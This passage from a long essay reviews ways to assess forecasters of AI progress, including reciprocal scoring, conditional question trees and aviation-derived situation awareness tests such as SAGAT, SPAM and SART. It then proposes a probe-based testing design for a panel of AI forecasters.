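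This shows only that the accurate forecasters didn't agree on a view that others could adopt. Near-term accuracy could still matter for long-run judgment. A record of 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in measured accuracy came from real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero.

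Nobody can yet check the long-run forecasts. The questions due in 2030 will test more directly whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over five to eight years, but that is still a much shorter span than the one to 2100.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for questions to resolve by asking forecasters to predict other forecasters' judgments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose randomly dividing people with excellent forecasting records into separate teams. Each team predicts the other team's median answer, for example on the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years. Both teams can get their scores within days, and the method also works for questions that will never resolve, such as which of two policies would reduce a risk more.

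The teams can't consult each other, so each has to work out what careful, well-informed people would conclude. If each team expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. But if each expected the other to make a lazy guess of 50%, both would score perfectly by guessing 50% too. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical.

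They call the result a silver standard. They propose asking forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's forecast on every long-run question, and trusting the second prediction only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict real outcomes. They report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy are highly correlated in the short run.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it is least reliable when a whole community has the same blind spot, as superforecasters seem to have had about AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by mid-2025. If the organisers had rewarded participants for predicting that figure, someone who said 2% would have had a squared error of almost zero, and someone who said 60% an error of 0.33. When AI systems reached gold level, the Brier penalties would have been 0.96 for the first and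 0.16 for the second. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the worse forecast and discouraged participants from giving a more accurate forecast than the group's.

Answers to questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid AI progress best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported as the chance of rapid progress.

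A panelist who thinks 30% is the most likely share of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are certain or very unsure. Similarly, a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

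### Looking for near-term questions that matter

Another approach still uses questions with checkable answers but chooses them for what the answers would show about the distant future. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The researchers asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. These events can form a tree with several levels, in which later events depend on earlier ones. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews.

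Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. The value of a question depends on how much the answer is expected to change someone's mind. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%, but would raise it to 6% after an event with a 20% chance and lower it to 1% otherwise. The average change is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 percentage points. A question about an event that would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening is worth much less, because the average change is about 0.1 points.

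McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights or access to services by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Popular questions about when AI would match human intelligence scored far lower.

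The comparison rests on the judgments of eight people, all fairly sceptical that AI will cause extinction. The experts, who were much more worried, put more value on questions about whether AI systems had been successfully aligned with human intentions. The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to reduce the work, but according to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

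A question can also score highly without being a good guide to the future, because the score measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about which events are warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve from 2030 onwards, whether forecasters change their views as much as they said they would.

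## How do aviation and military studies measure situation awareness?

Outcome scores need many resolved questions, and they show whether a forecaster was right but not why. Aviation researchers had a similar problem, because crashes are rare and a pilot who lands safely may still have been badly confused. In the late 1980s, researchers began testing what pilots know while flying. They call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

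The term "situation awareness" came from pilots and other operators rather than from psychologists. In *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, Gilson, Garland and Koonce (1994) link its loss to some of the best-known accidents involving human error, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Eastern Airlines crash in the Florida Everglades.

### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, developed the most widely used model of situation awareness, which has three levels. Suppose an airline pilot is flying towards an airport with a thunderstorm nearby.

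At the level of perception, the pilot notices that the tanks hold 4,000 kg of fuel, the engines burn 40 kg a minute, the airport is 30 minutes away, and planes there are waiting 10 minutes to land.

At the level of comprehension, the pilot works out what these facts mean for the flight. The fuel will last 100 minutes. The plane needs 30 minutes of fuel to reach the airport, 25 to reach another one if it can't land there, and 30 in reserve. That leaves 15 minutes for waiting, so a 10-minute delay is acceptable.

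At the projection level, the pilot expects the storm to reach the airport first and the delay to grow to 25 minutes. The plane will probably have to divert.

Each level depends on the one below. A pilot who misreads the fuel gauge will probably get the higher levels wrong too. A pilot who reads every instrument correctly but forgets the reserve will think there are 45 minutes of fuel to spare. A pilot could also avoid both mistakes and still assume that the delay will stay at 10 minutes.

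*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a paper for people who test military equipment, defines situation awareness by the operator's goals, so it covers only the information the task requires. Experts find that information faster than novices and infer more from it. But their expectations can make them miss contradictory evidence, such as an aircraft that isn't the type listed on the controller's paperwork.

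### Why good awareness and good outcomes can come apart

Good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The pilot who foresees the diversion may still choose a poor alternative airport, and another who never notices the storm may land safely because the storm changes course. In a chapter of the volume by Gilson and colleagues, Endsley notes that performance follows a long series of mental steps. A fighter pilot may lose a simulated battle because of missing information, heavy workload, a bad decision or a clumsy action, and each problem needs a different remedy.

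In a commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (conference proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings of Ohio State University discusses how even the best-informed person can be surprised. He uses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best anyone could reach with the information available, and actual awareness is what the operator has.

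An operator whose actual awareness falls short of what was attainable needs better training or displays. If attainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the operator did not have the necessary information in a usable form. For example, a pilot who diverts around a storm that later dissolves has made no mistake if the storm warning was the best information available.

Testing awareness separately can also reveal problems that don't show up in results. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* describes an experiment in which operators monitored an automated system. They understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. An automated system can work well for a long time before its operator's poor understanding matters.

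### Freezing the simulation

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1987. To prepare for it, researchers do a goal-directed task analysis, in which they interview experienced operators and list their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. For example, an air traffic controller who wants to prevent collisions needs to know where each aircraft is (perception), where it intends to go and how the weather affects it (comprehension), and whether its path will cross another's (projection). The researchers then turn these requirements into questions with checkable answers, called probes.

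Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley sets out the rest of the procedure. Participants practise with three to five freezes, then do the task in a simulator. The simulation freezes at random times, because participants learn to predict and prepare for freezes that are tied to particular events. Freezes are at least a minute apart, and none occurs in the first three to five minutes, because participants need time to build up a picture of the situation.

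Each time the simulation freezes, the displays go blank and participants answer as many probes as they can without talking to each other. In one probe, fighter pilots give the altitude of a particular aircraft on a scale from 0 to 70,000 feet. The simulation resumes after a set time, often two minutes, whether or not participants have finished.

The experimenters choose probes at random from the full list. If they asked only about altitude, participants would watch altitude more closely and neglect everything else, and a shift of attention would look like an improvement in awareness. Endsley found such a trade-off when testing a three-dimensional display, which made people more aware of altitude but less aware of distance and direction.

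The experimenters score the answers by comparing them with the simulator's record of the true situation. An answer is correct if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour of an aircraft's actual ground speed. Participants should guess when they are unsure, and blank answers count as wrong. The simulator may not hold the answers to probes about comprehension and projection, so an expert with access to all the information sometimes has to supply them. Scores for these levels therefore depend partly on human judgement.

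Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers to each probe are enough to test a display or other design. If 70% of the answers are correct and the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 answers and about 12 with 60. Samples of this size can reveal a large difference between two cockpit displays but would miss a small one.

### Timed probes, self-ratings and confidence

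Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which participants keep working and can see all their displays while they answer. Almost everyone can find the right answer, so the main measure is how quickly they answer. Participants therefore get credit for knowing where to look. A controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign, for example, but should be able to find it quickly.

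The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on people's ratings of themselves. Its developers asked Royal Air Force crews what they associated with good and poor awareness, and grouped the answers into three factors: the demand a situation makes on attention, the supply of attention available, and understanding of the situation. In their chapter in Gilson and colleagues, Taylor and Selcon propose combining the ratings as

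situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a pilot rates understanding at 44, demand at 20 and supply at 34 on a scale from 0 to 51. The SART score is 58. If only the demand rating changes, rising to 30, the score falls to 48 even though the pilot's understanding is the same. This is why critics say that SART largely measures workload.

A more basic weakness of self-ratings is that people can't report what they don't know they have missed. A pilot who hasn't seen an approaching aircraft may feel fully informed. Endsley suspects that self-ratings mostly measure confidence. Ratings given after a task also depend on how it went. Researchers who re-examined a missile test from the early 1980s found that pilots' ratings of their own awareness closely followed their success.

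Another method, Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), measures confidence rather than treating it as a source of error. In QUASA, which Barry McGuinness presented in 2004, participants judge whether statements about the situation are true or false and rate their confidence in each answer.

Suppose two officers each judge ten true statements and ten false ones. The first officer accepts eight of the true statements and two of the false ones, so 80% of the first officer's answers are correct. The second accepts all ten true statements but also six false ones, so 70% are correct, and all of the second officer's errors come from accepting false statements.

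If both give an average confidence of 80%, the first is well calibrated overall and the second is overconfident by 10 percentage points. With only 20 statements, though, the margin of error is almost 20 points. Someone who knows nothing will also get about half of true-or-false probes right by guessing.

| Measure | What participants do | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Answer probes during random freezes, with displays blank | Share of correct answers |
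| SPAM | Answer probes while working, with displays visible | Mainly the time taken to answer |
| SART | Rate their understanding and the demand on and supply of their attention | The three ratings, or a combined figure |
| QUASA | Judge statements true or false and rate their confidence | Accuracy, and how well confidence matches it |

### Three methods compared in air traffic control

*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) tested SAGAT, SPAM and SART on the same 12 air traffic control instructors, who had an average of almost 19 years' experience. Each instructor handled simulated traffic in three half-hour scenarios, one for each method. The SAGAT and SPAM scenarios each had six probes, three about the present and three about the future. For example, instructors had to say which of two aircraft was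 lower, or whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

The researchers measured performance in two ways. An expert watched and marked unsatisfactory behaviour on a standard form. The expert also counted the control actions still needed at the end of the scenario to move every flight safely out of the area. Fewer remaining actions meant more efficient control. The two measures hardly agreed, with correlations between −0.47 and 0.14 depending on the scenario, so whether awareness predicts good performance depends partly on how performance is measured.

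SAGAT answers and a workload rating together accounted for 74% of the variation in remaining actions. Controllers who answered more probes about the future correctly had fewer actions left, while those who answered more probes about the present correctly had more. The four controllers who did well on the present and poorly on the future had 24 actions left on average, compared with 8 for the two who showed the opposite pattern. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers can concentrate on the present at the expense of the future.

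The time controllers took to answer SPAM probes about the future accounted for only about 13% of the variation in remaining actions. Correct SPAM answers about the present, combined with a workload rating, accounted for 53% of the variation in the expert's marks, compared with 14% for SAGAT. Controllers who reported better understanding on SART had more actions left, the opposite of what one would expect from a good measure.

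These percentages are probably too high. The study had only 12 participants, and the researchers used software to select the best predictors from several candidates, with a lenient threshold for statistical significance. This procedure can easily select predictors that fit the data only by chance.

An earlier study of chess players by Durso's group supports the distinction between understanding the present and anticipating the future. Understanding of the current position separated novices from better players, but it did not separate intermediate players from masters. Questions about how the game would develop did separate those two groups. A single awareness score would hide this difference, so researchers need to score the levels separately.

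### Does measured awareness predict performance?

Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag report one of the larger air-combat studies in Garland and Endsley's volume. In 11 squadrons, 238 F-15 pilots rated themselves and their squadron-mates, and supervisors rated the pilots under them. A single supervisor's ratings were not very reliable (0.50, where 1 is perfect), but pooling several supervisors' ratings raised the reliability to 0.88.

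Bell and Waag then chose 40 of these pilots, covering the range of scores among flight leaders, to fly simulated missions for a week. Each pilot flew nine sorties of four engagements each. In a typical mission, two F-15s defended an airfield against two bombers and two fighters. At a set distance, the enemy fighters turned sharply and dived to break radar contact, which tested whether the F-15 pilots could keep track of them. Two retired fighter pilots, who didn't know the squadron ratings, watched and scored each engagement. Their scores correlated at 0.56 with the squadron ratings, so the ratings accounted for about 31% of the variation in them.

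That is a strong result for a test of this kind, but it's hard to say what the ratings measured. Squadron-mates' ratings of a pilot's awareness correlated at 0.98 with their ratings of the pilot's general fighting ability, and the observers in the simulator used a scale based on the squadrons' own. The study shows that colleagues can recognise a good fighter pilot, but it doesn't show that awareness makes the pilot good.

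Ratings of pilots by supervisors and squadron-mates correlated with each other at about 0.9, but pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with other people's ratings of them at only 0.45 to 0.57, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024 and finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would mean that awareness accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in performance.

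Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that Endsley found 47 studies, in fields including military operations and aviation, in which awareness predicted performance. A count of these studies doesn't show how strong the link is or how often other studies failed to find one. Endsley also invented SAGAT, so reviews by other people are stronger evidence.

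Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) carried out one such review because of concerns that awareness may not capture the mental processes behind good performance. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* summarises their results for several rating methods. SART predicted mission performance only weakly, and a scale on which soldiers rate their own awareness at each of Endsley's levels did not predict it. Observer ratings, including the type Bell and Waag used, predicted performance better.

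The same paper cites another meta-analysis by Endsley (2020), which indicates that people's SART ratings don't predict how well they answer probes. Researchers therefore have to measure how well informed people feel separately from how well informed they are. The paper advises testers not to rely on self-ratings when awareness is critical to the equipment under test.

Evidence from medicine is weaker. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of tests for medical staff, includes a study in which SAGAT scores accounted for 50% of the variation in teamwork ratings in one scenario and 55% in another. But the reviewers graded the evidence very low quality.

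In two other studies they covered, the SAGAT probes had internal consistencies of 0.64 and 0.76. Internal consistency measures how consistently the same people do well across the probes, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A low figure may mean that the test is unreliable or that the probes measure different abilities. In Durso's study, SAGAT scores on questions about the present and questions about the future had a correlation of only 0.35.

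### Awareness in teams

A team can fail even when one member knows the crucial fact. Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared awareness covers only the information that two or more members need. An air operations officer and an army supply officer may both need to know that a storm is coming, but one has to work out how it will affect flights and the other how it will affect trucks.

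To measure shared awareness, researchers give two people the same probes and compare their answers. There are five possible results: both people are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. In the last case, they may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) argue that shared awareness should count only if it is accurate. Their example is a situation with seven relevant facts.

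| | True facts reported | False facts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8, 9 |
| Person 2 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |

There are seven facts to know. Person 1 makes seven claims, but two are false, so Person 1 has missed two of the facts. The two people agree on four claims, but one of those is false, so they accurately share only three of the seven facts. Saner and colleagues suggest that many existing methods inflate scores because they don't penalise people for believing false or irrelevant things.

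They tested their approach on 17 people training to coordinate the rescue of missing or captured personnel for the US military. Over three days, the trainees worked through five simulated emergencies of increasing difficulty. The first involved a capsized fishing boat, and by the last, a hostile government had taken the survivors of a downed plane hostage and the trainees had to deal with an ambassador and the Red Cross.

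Saner and colleagues found that people less closely connected to the central coordinating team shared more awareness, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The result is tentative because only 17 people took part. They form 136 possible pairs, but each person belongs to 16 of them, so one trainee with unusual answers could affect many comparisons.

The National Academies cite five studies that found team awareness predicted team performance and four that found shared awareness did, with one study in both groups.

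### Objections and replies

Explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. An investigator may say that a pilot crashed because of poor awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that awareness was poor. For this reason, Billings warns against using the concept to explain human error. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring awareness before they know the outcome. If they freeze a simulation ten minutes before a crash and find that the pilot has the altitude wrong, they have evidence of poor awareness that doesn't depend on the crash.

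Critics also complain that researchers have never agreed on what situation awareness is. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes the researchers Sarter and Woods, who said that people mostly used the phrase intuitively, without a commonly accepted definition. Gary Reid, who studied mental workload for the US Air Force, replies in Garland and Endsley's volume that such concepts can be more or less useful, but not right or wrong. He says researchers should create situations in which awareness ought to differ and check whether the measure detects it. If it doesn't, either the measure or the concept needs to change.

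Comparing someone's answers with the truth also requires agreement about what the truth is. Lloyd Hitchcock, a specialist in air traffic control, gives the example of altitude, which can mean height above the ground or height above sea level. Experimenters can specify in the probe which height they mean, but it's harder to define the correct answer to a question about what a situation means.

Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory, because participants can't see their displays when they answer. Controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT probes about information that would normally be on their screens. Endsley found that people could answer for five or six minutes after a freeze without their memories fading. That shows they don't forget during the test, but they could still fail a question about a fact they never memorised because it was always on the screen. SPAM avoids this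 problem by leaving the displays visible.

In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator*, people who practised a memory exercise for two weeks improved their scores on both SAGAT and SART. Better memory may have helped them answer the SAGAT probes, or it may have helped them keep track of the flight. The improvement in SART, a self-rating that doesn't test recall, is some evidence that they kept track of the flight better, but people may also rate themselves more highly after two weeks of training.

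Freezing a simulation to test people might change how they perform, and so might expecting the test. Endsley examined this with six former fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no freeze, in another third they were told there might be one but none came, and in the rest the simulation froze for two minutes. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions (p = 0.86). The pilots themselves were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the differences in losses could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22).

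This makes a large effect unlikely, but six pilots are too few to rule out a small one. Endsley suggests running half of all trials without freezes as a check. Asking questions during the task doesn't solve the problem, because it gives busy people something extra to do and may draw their attention to whatever the question is about. In Durso's study, controllers took almost ten seconds to answer the phone line used for the SPAM probes, and another four to answer the question. Bell and Waag decided against probes altogether because they wanted a method that would also work in real aircraft.

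Some researchers object to treating awareness as something inside one person's head. A group led by Jamie Gorman defines team awareness as coordinated perception and action. On this view, a crew with good instruments and communication may respond well even if no member could answer every probe. Members who all answer well might also fail to pass on a warning. Those who favour probes reply that a team depends on the right person having the right information, and that probes can show who lacks it.

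Researchers can also test a team and its equipment together by planting a problem and seeing whether anyone deals with it. Durso and colleagues did this in two further scenarios, with errors such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly. Controllers noticed 50% of the planted errors when working alone and 54% with a partner. Those who did well alone did not tend to do well with a partner, and none of the three awareness measures predicted how many errors a controller would notice alone. However, each scenario had only four scored errors, so noticing one more raised a controller's score by 25 percentage points.

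## How could the same tests be given to AI forecasters?

Probes let researchers check what a pilot knows without waiting for a crash. For AI forecasters, a similar test could show whether a wrong forecast came from outdated facts, a misreading of those facts, or a misjudgment of how fast things would change. (AI researchers often use "situational awareness" in another sense. *AI Awareness* (2025), for example, applies the three levels to what AI systems themselves grasp about their surroundings.)

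### Earlier uses outside aviation

The closest precedent comes from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service has used Endsley's theory to teach new forecasters how to decide on storm warnings, according to Heinselman and LaDue (2013). In *A Qualitative Analysis of NWS Forecasters’ Use of Phased-Array Radar Data*, Bowden and Heinselman studied 12 forecasters who worked through recorded storms as if they were live. Half received new radar data every minute, and the other half every five minutes. Afterwards, each forecaster watched a replay of their screen and described what they had been seeing, thinking and doing. The researchers sorted these statements into perceptions, comprehensions and projections.

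Forecasters with one-minute updates reported significantly more perceptions in both cases (p = 0.045 and 0.041), but the differences in comprehension and projection were not significant. Their median warning came 21.5 minutes before the severe weather, compared with 17.3 minutes for the others. In one storm, a forecaster with five-minute updates saw rotation strengthen between two scans, expected it to reach the ground, and issued a tornado warning. A colleague with one-minute updates had drafted the same warning but saw the rotation break up and correctly decided not to issue it.

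Bowden and Heinselman counted statements but did not score whether each was true, and the counts were a poor guide to individual skill. One forecaster reported few perceptions but outperformed most of the others, probably because they knew the storm's environment well and ignored irrelevant detail. Another struggled to put a largely automatic thought process into words. Questions with checkable answers would avoid both problems.

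Cyber defence resembles AI forecasting in one respect. *Evaluation of Cyber Situation Awareness Theory, Techniques and Applications* (2024) notes that analysts sift through terabytes of data a day while intruders may stay hidden for long periods. According to Nixon and McGuinness (2013), researchers in this field have mostly used the three levels to judge how well systems perform. But *CyberCog* (Rajivan, 2011) describes a simulated task for measuring the awareness of individual analysts and teams, and *Measuring the Unseen* proposes a score for people training on simulated networks.

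In intelligence analysis, Scholtz and Morse observed analysts at work to develop measures for their software, as described in *In Depth Observational Studies of Professional Intelligence Analysts*. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that people who used a structured technique found and interpreted critical information they might otherwise have missed, and became more accurate. Both studies concern how people handle information they already have, rather than how they forecast events months ahead.

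IARPA's forecasting tournament provides the best evidence on whether current knowledge improves forecasts. Mellers and colleagues gave 743 forecasters true-or-false tests of current affairs, with 35 items in the first year and 50 in the second. One item was whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute, which is very close to a perception probe. Scores on the two tests correlated at −0.18 and −0.20 with Brier scores, where lower is better, so knowledge accounted for only 3–4% of the variation in accuracy.

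The correlations were weak partly because the tests were unreliable, with internal consistencies of 0.53 and 0.64. Correcting for this and for noise in the Brier scores strengthens the correlations to about −0.26 and −0.27, which are still modest. But the tests covered general current affairs, and questions about the facts behind a particular forecast might predict its accuracy better.

No published study seems to have given AI forecasters a test of situation awareness, so the design below is a proposal. Existing surveys of opinion about AI lack an answer key. For example, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes a survey on how people thought AI was changing their work and what they expected next, but others can't easily check what respondents said about their own jobs.

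### Building the test

To test a panel of 12 AI forecasters, its organisers would begin, as in aviation, by asking experienced forecasters what they need to know. To forecast the best score on a benchmark in six months, for example, a forecaster needs to know the current best score, how fast scores have been rising, and which models are due for release. They also need to know whether developers may have trained their models on the problems, and how many of the benchmark's own answers are wrong, since this limits how high a score can go. Finally, they need to know how much room for improvement remains, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

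Similar lists for company revenue, computing power, adoption and regulation would give the organisers material for a bank of perhaps 150 probes. Here are four examples:

| Level | Probe | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR has published? | METR's figure on the day of the test (3.1 hours on May 8, 2026) |
| Comprehension | True or false: this is the longest time an AI system can work without help. | False. It is the time a skilled human needs for the task. |
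| Comprehension | A model scores 90% on a named programming benchmark. The organisers asked it to build 20 small applications. How many worked? | The result of a trial the organisers ran beforehand and kept secret |
| Projection | What will METR's longest published time horizon at 80% success be in six months? | METR's figure on that date |

The probe about applications is based on a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. A forecaster could agree with this without knowing how large the gap is between benchmark accuracy and practical ability. If the organisers run a trial, they can ask forecasters to predict a number rather than say whether they agree.

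The organisers should fix every answer, source and tolerance before the test and leave a copy with someone outside the panel. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept a near miss from a forecaster they respect. For projection probes they can fix only the source and the rules, since the answer doesn't exist yet.

Evaluators should also ask perception probes before giving the panel any background information. A LEAP panelist who repeated the briefing's outdated figure for AI-assisted work would have shown only that they had read the briefing.

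Panelists would give their confidence with every answer. For a numerical probe, this would be the chance that their answer is within the tolerance, such as five percentage points. The organisers should report accuracy and calibration separately, because a panelist could answer every question with an absurd number, give it a 0% chance of being right, and be perfectly calibrated.

Some evidence favors probes over self-ratings for this kind of work. Salmon's *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compares three methods on a planning task, which is closer to forecasting than flying is. Only scores from probes, which involve freezing the task and asking questions, correlated significantly with performance. Ratings and interviews after the task did not, and no two methods agreed significantly with each other.

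### Two forecasters, one wrong forecast

Suppose that on March 1, the best score on a benchmark of office tasks is 60%, and half of the best system's failures happen because it can't read scanned documents. Ana and Ben both forecast a best score of 66% for September 1. The score turns out to be 80%, so their forecasts are equally accurate, each 14 points too low.

| | Correct answer | Ana | Ben |
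|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on March 1 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Share of failures caused by scanned documents | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Original forecast for September 1 | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Forecast after learning the best score on March 1 | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| Forecast after also learning the cause of the failures | 80% | 78% | 78% |

Ana had failed to perceive a change, a new model released in February, so she started from a score that was 12 points too low. The 18-point gain she expected was nearly right. Ben knew the current score but failed to comprehend what it meant. He expected slow progress because he thought the system's failures had many unrelated causes. Ana needs to follow new releases more closely, while Ben should spend more time studying AI systems' mistakes.

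The last two rows add a step to the aviation method. After the panelists have answered, the organisers reveal the correct answers one at a time and ask for a new forecast after each. This tests whether a mistake affected the forecast. If Ana had stayed at 66% after learning the true score, her outdated figure would not explain her error. The two points of error that remain after both corrections come from how she projected forward.

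Only the original forecasts should count towards anyone's record. Panelists may also change a forecast only because they think the organisers expect them to. To check for this, the organisers could give some panelists a correction unrelated to their forecast and see whether they change the forecast anyway.

Ana's confidence in her 48% figure also matters. If she was 90% sure of it, she had no reason to look it up. If she was only 40% sure, she knew her information might be out of date but made her forecast without checking, which is a different habit to correct.

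### Reference material, surprise and repetition

Pilots can't see their displays during a SAGAT freeze, but forecasters normally work with the internet open. In *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a computer simulation over several days and answered probes with the display either covered or visible. Working memory predicted their scores only when the display was covered, and it mattered more for perception than for projection. Practice improved scores on perception and comprehension probes, but only with the display covered.

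A test without reference material would therefore partly measure memory, which forecasters hardly need. But if panelists could look everything up, an AI assistant would find most of the perception answers in seconds, and the test would reveal little about what they knew when they made their forecasts. The best solution is to have panelists answer first without notes, then give them an hour to look things up and revise. If someone gets a probe wrong at first but right after the hour, the information was available and they had not used it. If they still get it wrong, the information may have been too hard to find. With only 12 panelists, the organisers could run the first part by video call to discourage searching.

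The projection probes should come first, because a question about the current score may remind people to think about it before they forecast.

People who work over months are harder to surprise than people in a simulator. If the organisers test once every calendar month, panelists who haven't been tested by the 25th will start reading up. A better rule is to give each working day a 1 in 20 chance of being a test day. Tests would then come about once a month on average, and panelists couldn't use the date of the last one to predict the next. There would be a 13% chance of going 40 working days without a test, but the unpredictability is worth that risk. Everyone should take the test on the same day, since the right answers change, and the organisers should draw the probes at random from the bank so that cramming on one subject doesn't help.

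A single short test reveals very little about an individual, so the tests would be repeated monthly. A session of 15 probes, with five at each level, would take about half an hour and give 60 answers per level in a year, for a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With quarterly sessions, the margin would be 20 points, too wide to tell most people's strengths from their weaknesses.

The tournament's current affairs tests suggest that even a year is too short. Mellers and colleagues would have needed roughly 110 to 125 items to reach a reliability of 0.8, according to a standard formula for how reliability rises with the number of items. That many items would take about two years of monthly sessions for each level. Numerical probes might need fewer, because they are harder to guess than true-or-false items.

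The organisers can also collect evidence between tests. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* proposes measuring soldiers' awareness from the reports they already send. Commanders list the essential facts they need, and testers count how many of these the soldiers report and how many are correct. Nobody has yet validated this method. An AI panel's organisers could do the same with the written reasons forecasters give for their predictions. This wouldn't interrupt the forecasters, but they don't write down everything they know, so a missing fact would be only weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't know it.

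### What a panel knows jointly

Twelve individual scores don't show what the panel knows as a group. In their study of rescue trainees, Saner and colleagues calculated how similar two people's awareness was on each question as

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the answers each person got right. This formula compares how accurate two people are, not what they know. If each gets half of the answers right, their similarity is 1, even if they were right about entirely different things. For a forecasting panel, it would be better to compare the answers themselves.

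The penalty for counting emergencies that didn't exist would also transfer well. Trainees first said how many emergencies they were aware of, and someone who reported four when there were three had the rest of their score multiplied by 0.67. Similarly, forecasters could list the companies whose models have passed a certain threshold and lose marks for naming any that haven't. People who follow AI through rumours may believe many things that never happened, and ordinary probes would rarely reveal these false beliefs.

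The panel would learn most from the probes that few or none of its members answered correctly. If only two of the twelve members know that a score has doubled, the panel's median forecast will hardly move. Sharing information before the final forecast could fix that. If nobody knows, the panel needs new members or new sources.

If each of the 12 members had an independent 50% chance of knowing each answer, there would be only about one probe in 4,096 that no member could answer. Even one such probe in a test of 15 would suggest that the members rely on the same sources, or that the question was unusually obscure. The organisers should also look for wrong answers that most members share, since the panel is likely to be confident about these.

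### Where the analogy fails

A simulator records the exact altitude of every aircraft, but nobody has a complete record of what AI can do. Companies keep some of their models and results secret, and the published evidence can be imprecise. Studies suggest that the algorithms behind language models become about three times as efficient each year, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence is consistent with anything from two to six times. Over three years, tripling each year gives a 27-fold improvement, but the range runs from 8-fold to 216-fold. A probe that accepted only 27-fold as correct would penalize people for reasonable uncertainty.

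Perception probes should ask about the public record, such as the best score that a named organisation has published, rather than the best score that any AI could achieve. That way, a company insider who knows about a stronger unreleased model could still answer correctly. However, the test can't detect whether forecasters understand what companies keep secret, which may matter most for what happens next.

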